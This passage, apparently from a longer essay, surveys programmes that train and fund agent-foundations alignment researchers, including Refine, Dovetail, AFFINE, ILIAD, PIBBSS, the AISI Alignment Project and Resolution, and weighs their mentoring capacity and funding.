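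Agent foundations is only a small part of MATS. *Why I funded PIBBSS* classifies about half of the technical research that MATS supports as basic research, a category that also includes interpretability and the evaluation of AI models. But at least one learner has become a mentor. Alex Altair, who now leads the research group Dovetail, was a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar, according to the group.

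In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, started an incubator called Refine to produce independent researchers with original agendas. It saw no existing programme devoted to this. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* also complains that newcomers could hardly get any feedback, because most of it came from other researchers, whom newcomers usually did not know. Refine took five people for three months, fully paid, and Adam Shimi, who ran it, gave them feedback on their ideas.

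Shimi scored the result as zero out of five in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research, but it was not radically different from established approaches. Another was still working out what to do, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one needed to learn more before starting on alignment. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

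He mostly blamed the way he had designed the programme. He had advertised on websites and chat groups that people interested in alignment already read, so he had no real chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He had also spent much of the programme on two ideas of his own, and later wished he had begun with a survey of existing research and exercises in finding its flaws. He did not plan a second round, partly because he thought MATS was doing the job well and partly because he had come to doubt the programme's aim. He wrote that training other people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what alignment requires to the next generation.

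Five people are too few to say much about whether incubators work. Even if each had a 20% chance of producing a radically new agenda, which would be extremely high, there would be about a one in three chance that none of them did. Shimi's target was also very demanding. By the standards of most training programmes, two people out of five doing their own research after three months is a good result.

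Altair's Dovetail fellowship aimed more modestly to get people working on problems he had already chosen. For the first round, which began in late 2024, he received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. He also added someone from an earlier project. He turned some applicants down because they knew too little mathematics, and others because they knew so much that he could not help them. He paid the fellows $25 an hour from a $60,000 grant, and by mid-February he had spent about $24,000 on roughly 1,000 hours of their time.

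The fellows spent most of the first three months getting up to speed, as had happened in the earlier project. They wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two that set out ideas they had not yet formalised, but no papers. Dovetail attributes this mainly to the subject, because someone doing experiments can train a small model and write up whatever happens within three months, while agent foundations seems to take longer. Altair conceded that others had managed comparable results in that time, so some of the fault might be his. He extended the fellowship by four months.

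He was frank about his limits as a mentor. In three years of research he had not produced a result, and he could not keep up with the technical work of four people, even on projects he had given them. He let them choose what interested them most, so they ended up with four different projects. He later thought some of them would have been equally happy working together.

The next round had more time and money. Dovetail (2025) offered ten weeks' work at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and said it might extend some places to a year. By then Altair and his co-leader thought people needed about six weeks to learn enough to see how the concepts related to the research problems. They also published a list of possible projects. One was to improve a theorem by Richens and colleagues by replacing its set of goals with a more plausible one.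 The theorem is that any policy able to achieve every goal in the set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment.

One fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, extended the theorem in another direction, to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world, and Dovetail announced a public talk on the result. This is modest but good evidence that someone can go from a public list of problems to new mathematics in less than a year. Dovetail expected applicants to know graduate-level mathematics already, so the fellowship did not have to teach it.

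### Newcomers who teach each other

AFFINE, the network that had tried to raise money for MIRI's former researchers, held a month-long seminar for thirty people near Prague in the spring of 2026. Its organisers think there are too few good mentors, and that following one discourages the independence they want from future theorists. They built an app where participants could list topics they could explain, and others could book sessions with them. AFFINE reports that participants learned mostly from each other.

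The organisers wanted people to think about the whole problem without worrying about results. They told participants that nobody would judge them on their output, but the participants did not believe it and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory, not for anything they could make much headway on in a month.

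The seminar still needed many experts. The organisers thank 19 mentors, including Kosoy and Abram Demski, though some attended only part of the time. Next time they want to assign each participant a mentor and begin with a more deliberate introduction to the hard problems. Peer teaching probably saves mentors time, but it has not yet been shown to work without them.

A month later, participants rated the seminar 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. They were also still in touch with about seven other participants on average, which may matter more, because people who can ask each other about a definition or a draft have some of what a newcomer wants from a mentor. These figures don't measure whether anyone became better at research, and it would be too early to tell.

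The ILIAD conferences bring newcomers and established researchers together for less time. The first was in 2024 and the third in August 2026. Iliad (2025) invited more than 100 people to Berkeley for five days, with free tickets and help with travel for those who needed it. Scott Garrabrant was among the confirmed guests that year. Participants propose and lead the sessions. The conference can end someone's isolation and help them find collaborators, but five days is too short to learn to do research.

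Iliad, which organises the conferences, now also runs a month-long course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Agent foundations is one of the course's topics. About twenty people helped develop the lecture notes and exercises for the April 2026 course, and Iliad has published this material with solutions to the mathematical exercises. Students who do very well may go on to a mentored fellowship of about three months.

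This seems a sensible division of labour. Altair's fellows spent most of their first three months on background, which one teacher can explain to a whole class. If they had learned it beforehand, Altair could have spent that time on their research. The course covers many subjects besides agent foundations, though, so a student would still have some background to learn.

### Researchers from other fields

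PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, looks for people who already know how to do research in another subject. Its fellowship, which began in 2022, pairs them with AI safety mentors for three months. For summer 2026, it invited researchers in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics to apply, and offered $4,000 a month and help with housing in London. Kosoy was to be one of the mentors. She mainly wanted PhD students and postdocs who had already proved original theorems, and most of her projects involved writing a fuller and more rigorous account of an idea in her research programme.

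PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 fellowship reports that one fellow got a postdoctoral offer as a direct result and began setting up an AI safety scholarship programme in Argentina. Another, Aron Vallinder, applied ideas about cultural evolution to language models. This work is useful but some way from agent foundations. Shimi observed that even PIBBSS, which had recruited a more varied group than he had, struggled with the subjects furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

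In the 2023 dialogue about strengthening the field, mattmacdermott suggested reversing the usual mentoring arrangement. The many junior people who had read a great deal about alignment but had no mentor could work as research assistants to the many experienced academics who had relevant skills but knew nothing about alignment. For example, a junior person could assist an expert in information theory, and the two could look for a connection between that field and alignment. mattmacdermott first called the idea Anti-MATS, but renamed it Reverse MATS when people thought he opposed the programme.

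The junior person would contribute knowledge of alignment that the academic may lack. People who read about alignment regularly know, for example, that an AI system may not end up with the goal its training rewarded. An academic who starts from first principles could miss this and build a research programme on the assumption that it will.

Nora Ammann, another participant in the dialogue, liked the general direction but did not want it to centre on junior assistants. She thought senior people would need workshops, retreats and a network of peers, and that open applications would not reach them. She had also seen people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency and lose sight of AI risk. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel added that ideas, rather than money, persuade academics. They have spent years learning particular methods and have to believe these can solve the problem.

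mattmacdermott accepted that someone would have to approach the academics one by one. He expected this to work best with people who already had some interest in alignment, and gave Daniel Murfet as a likely example. Murfet has since given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at the alignment organisation Timaeus. His case shows that senior mathematicians can be persuaded to move, though it was not a trial of Reverse MATS. For a cold approach, mattmacdermott knew of no introduction that made a common-sense case for studying agency and also looked respectable enough for an academic to cite in support of a project. Here the shortage of good texts, which newcomers complain about, also makes it harder to recruit their future teachers.

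A residency that PIBBSS advertised with Iliad for 2026 partly provides what mattmacdermott wanted. Academics spend six weeks doing mathematical research that builds on what they already know, with a mentor's help, and finish with a research proposal. PIBBSS says Iliad will then help them submit it to outside funders, whose funding might let them start a group at their own university.

### Money for theory in universities

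Academics can also get money for alignment theory without joining anyone's programme. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, and more than 800 people or teams from 466 institutions applied in the first round. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the institute shortlisted 101 proposals, worked with the applicants to improve them, and funded 60. By then, total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

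Most of this is not for agent foundations. Of the three projects the institute describes at length, the closest is by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. But the fund's published list of problems includes some from the field. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* cites Kosoy in one problem, which is to find a way to describe possible environments, favouring simple descriptions, that lets a computer work out both the best plan and how much an agent loses by having to learn which environment it is in. The time needed for each calculation should grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the description.

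A computer scientist who has never met anyone from MIRI can read that, see whether it suits their methods and apply for money to work on it. Thomas Kwa was also asking for this kind of thing when he told the field to talk about problems.

Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon is an older example of academic support. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave it $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to work on the decision theory and game theory that advanced AI systems would need to cooperate. The grant also supports workshops, online seminars and visitors. One advantage of universities over short fellowships is that a PhD student normally has a supervisor for several years.

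### Paying people to explain

Dovetail's four explanatory posts are a small example of paid distillation, which means paying someone to make existing research easier to learn. Altair thinks that good researchers are often poor explainers, and that the way academics get published makes their papers harder to read than necessary. He encourages fellows to write explanations early, while they are already reading the papers, which also shows them what they don't yet understand.

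Explaining existing work takes time that could have gone into new results, and Altair admits he may have the balance between the two wrong. But it costs little money. The people who made the infra-Bayesianism videos spent about 320 hours on them after learning the subject, which would have cost $8,000 at Dovetail's rate of $25 an hour. If the videos save each later student 40 hours, eight students would save as much time as the makers spent.

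Kosoy's projects for PIBBSS fellows work similarly. A newcomer learns one idea thoroughly, checks the mathematics with someone who knows it, and writes a text that other people can use. These projects help newcomers learn results much more than they help them learn to choose problems, because the mentor has already picked the idea.

### Employers and funders in 2026

Two years after MIRI closed its agent foundations team, the field has a much richer employer, Resolution. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a $108 million grant, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded MIRI $3.75 million in 2017. By August 2026 Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

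Agent foundations is one of many areas that interest Resolution, along with the theory of how neural networks learn and ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The team that Gillen announced, with Demski, Garrabrant and others from MIRI, will therefore get only part of the money. Resolution hopes to use some of the field's ideas on current language models without waiting for a complete theory. It also intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking for results that might be dangerous. This reverses the default MIRI adopted in 2018 and should let outsiders see much more of what the team tries.

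Resolution will do less for beginners, at least for now. It aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, but at its launch it had no plans to recruit or develop people who still needed substantial mentoring. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* acknowledges that this could hurt beginners, because experienced researchers are scarce and the new organisation will compete with everyone else for them.

Well-paid jobs keep people in a field, but they can slow its growth if they leave those people less time to teach. In the growth model's first case, the number of mentors grows by 20% a year. If a good employer halved the rate at which mentors leave but gave them time for only one learner a year instead of three, growth would fall to 5%.

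Most of the teaching in 2026 is happening elsewhere. Dovetail advertised another ten-week fellowship for people based in the UK. Iliad (2026) added three fellowship rounds before the end of the year, saying that time was short and that it had plenty of good applicants. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January and would like to start a longer fellowship. Its costs suggest why short programmes are more common. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* asked for $180,000 for the seminar alone and about $1.6 million for the seminar and a full fellowship.

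A beginner in 2026 therefore has many more ways to get a few weeks or months of guidance than in 2018. Guidance that lasts a year or more is harder to find, except perhaps in a PhD with a sympathetic supervisor or in one of the few fellowships that can run that long. Resolution has asked for ideas for creating posts for younger researchers who have their own research agendas.

### AI models and the work of mentors

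Some researchers say that AI models have changed how they work. Demski told AFFINE's organisers that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, meaning he could now keep making progress with it. The organisers found a later model, Fable, much better still at technical mathematics. Demski and the organisers were describing research, and did not say that a model had taken over any of a mentor's teaching.

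AFFINE's organisers expect AI models to keep improving fastest at precisely stated problems whose answers are easy to check. They think people will still have to find the right questions, and will struggle to judge answers to questions they could not have worked on themselves. That would make the skill newcomers find hardest to learn from texts more valuable.

Resolution's founders take a similar view of the present but are more hopeful about changing it. They wrote that people learn which theorems are worth proving through long experience and intensive mentoring, and that models did not yet have this tacit knowledge to the same degree as the best researchers. They plan to give experts many chances to use their judgement and to collect data that models can learn it from, so in effect some of the most experienced people in the field will be mentoring models. If this works, beginners might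 one day consult those models too, but Resolution mainly wants to use them to automate research.

### Numbers, quality and variety

mattmacdermott's case for growth is that people have spent very little time looking for a good theory of agents, so it is too early to conclude that there isn't one. He would like many people with different kinds of expertise to try, in the hope that a few of them find something fundamental. Gietelink Oldenziel also wants many bets, each of them very specific. He guesses that at least 90% of academic work in science and engineering is irrelevant or bad, but that a few small groups build up deep knowledge over many years. Outsiders find it hard to tell which groups these are. If he is right, a funder who backs only work that already looks impressive will miss some of the best.

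Apprenticeship adds researchers more easily than it adds new approaches. Ten mentors could become 62 in a decade, as in the model's first case, but the field might still have only ten approaches if every learner took up their mentor's. Selection can narrow the range further. Iliad selects applicants on their estimated mathematical strength, and Altair rejected some people because their interests were too far from his. Both policies are reasonable for a programme that has to teach the people it admits, but the field needs some programmes that choose differently.

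Short programmes also affect which problems people work on. AFFINE's organisers argue that anyone who must produce something presentable in a few months has to accept an existing way of looking at the subject, because finding a new one takes longer. Refine is some evidence for this. It asked for radically new agendas after three months, and the two participants who settled on research stayed fairly close to what others were doing.

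Variety also creates difficulties, many of them for mentors. Altair struggled to follow four unrelated projects, and would probably have been more use to four people working on one. Someone who brings methods from economics or biology may need a mentor who understands both those methods and alignment, and very few people do. Ammann's suggestion seems the most practical. It lets people differ widely in their methods and assumptions, but keeps them to a fairly narrow set of questions and makes sure they talk to each other. They can then at least tell when someone else has made progress.

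Funding is coming from fewer sources, at least at the top. Resolution plans to let its research directors choose their own topics and staff, which should protect different approaches within the organisation. But it has started with a single funder, and it employs several of the people who lost their jobs together in 2024, when MIRI's leaders stopped believing in their work. A similar loss of confidence could put them all out of work again. Resolution has set aside a small budget for grants to researchers elsewhere, and even a little of that would help Dovetail considerably, since it ran its first fellowship on $60,000.
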